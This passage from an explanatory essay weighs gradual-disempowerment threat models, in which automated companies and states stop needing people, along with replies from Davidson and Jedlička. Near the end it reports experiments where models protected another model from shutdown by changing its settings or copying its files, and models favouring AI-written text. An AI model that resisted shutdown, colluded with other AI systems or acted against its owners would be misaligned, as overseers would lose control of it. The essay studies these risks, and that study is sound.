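Critch's other stories describe a slower process in which nobody decides to take anything from humans. Software that helps managers run companies soon does the job better than they do, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they can keep going without outside business. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so few people have reason to complain.

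Eventually even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short, and humans die out. (Oxygen is the least convincing of these, since burning all the world's known reserves of fossil fuel would use up only a small part of it.)

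In one version, some governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Other countries regulate less and attract more business, and the strict ones have to relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company would change little, because another would take over its role.

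Critics of the story ask why the companies' owners, who also need to eat and breathe, would let this happen. If each company's AI manager did what its owners wanted, it would put as much effort into securing food as into building factories. Owners could spend the profits on whatever they liked without making the company less efficient.

Critch replies that competition would wear down the owners' control. At first an AI manager consults its board often. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the manager to act without asking, even if it warns that the board will like the results less. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards fail to agree. Small departures from what the owners want can then compound. If each of 1,000 decisions preserved 99.9 per cent of what they wanted, only about 37 per cent would be left (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

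Errors accumulate like this only if they all go in the same direction and nobody corrects them. Every owner would notice a food shortage long before it killed them, so Critch's story works only if they lose the power to act as well as fail to pay attention. A government acting alone can also prevent some of the harm by protecting its own farmland and water, although it may lose some business. It would need other countries' cooperation to protect itself from the heat that everyone's machines release.

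### What if states no longer need their people?

Governments might not want to protect that farmland. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well today partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. Companies therefore need people as customers and workers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police.

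If AI systems did the work of employees, soldiers and police, people would lose influence even where they kept the vote. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. Governments know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. With automated police, a government could break up protests before they grew, without depending on people to obey its orders.

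Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for necessities, as in Moravec's squeeze. Neither outcome requires AI systems to plan a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to support everyone would not prevent the worse outcome, but only shift the problem to the government. Citizens have some power over a government that relies on their taxes. They would lose that power if AI companies funded it instead, and the government would gain power over them because they would depend on it for income just as it stopped needing them.

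Their evidence comes partly from countries that live mainly on oil or other natural resources, whose governments tend to answer less to their citizens. Yet several Gulf monarchies support their citizens generously, though they give them little say and treat foreign workers much worse. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and after half a century of oil income it remains one, with a generous welfare state. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the economic conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, and no country has yet been able to do without its people altogether.

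The researcher Tom Davidson gives the main economic reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. If AI systems can't own anything, all the income from their work goes to the people who own them, so humanity as a whole keeps its wealth. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could copy them until those wages fell very low, or tax more than half of them away. (Legal rights of the kind that Salib and Goldstein propose would remove the first of these protections.)

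Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal. He thinks it is about ten times more likely that a few people will hold extreme power, or that badly designed AI will cause a catastrophe, than that all humans will lose power even though AI systems do what their developers want.

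This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would remain in charge. But it does little to reassure people who own nothing, because they would then depend on what those few chose to give them. It also relies on AI being truthful, but Davidson himself describes a world in which people prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger, while companies that use less trustworthy AI grow faster.

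Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a sociologist's objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which each loss of influence leads to further losses and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make its customers withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. Similarly, people who expected to lose their jobs and land to AI might force a change of course years before that happened.

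This kind of resistance is most likely to succeed early on, while companies and governments still need workers and soldiers. If people waited until they were poor, they might face the automated police that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Davidson thinks a gradual loss of power would at least give people time to understand the danger and respond, with help from AI. But they would have to notice the danger while they could still respond, and cheap goods and rising incomes could hide it for a long time.

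### Do today's AI systems side with each other?

Rivalry can protect humans only if AI systems behave as rivals, and some experiments suggest that they may favour each other. In a 2025 study in PNAS, Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films. A person had written the description of one item in each pair, and a language model had written the other. The models tended to choose the item described by a language model, and did so more often than a small group of human judges.

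The human judges were included to check whether the AI-written descriptions were simply better, but there were so few of them that the comparison is rough. A preference for a style of writing also isn't loyalty, and a model may not know who wrote a text. The preference could still harm people. If companies let AI systems choose their suppliers, a seller who wrote his own advertisements might lose business to one who used AI, without any system intending to favour its own kind.

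In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether AI models would protect one another. They put leading models into invented work situations in which another model was due to be shut down. Some models tried to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the shutdown settings or copying the other model's files elsewhere. They sometimes protected a model that had been uncooperative towards them, though they did more for one that had cooperated. The situations were artificial, and a model that protects another from shutdown would not necessarily join it against people. Still, models that protect each other without being told to are less reliable as guards over each other, and Hinton's plan for AI "mothers" depends on such guards.

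METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in found that many of OpenAI's agents had acted together, but this is only weak evidence of how systems with different goals would treat each other.

Copies of one AI model are not rivals if they share the same goals, so they count as one party in the coalition model. Suppose that humans have 1 unit of power and three AI systems have 3, 4 and 5. If the systems with 3 and 4 are copies of the same model, together they have 7 of the 13 units, a majority, and can expel both the humans and the system with 5. Copies may still compete if their owners give them different instructions, for example if two companies use the same model to bid for a field. They remain rivals only as long as those instructions matter more to them than the goals they share.
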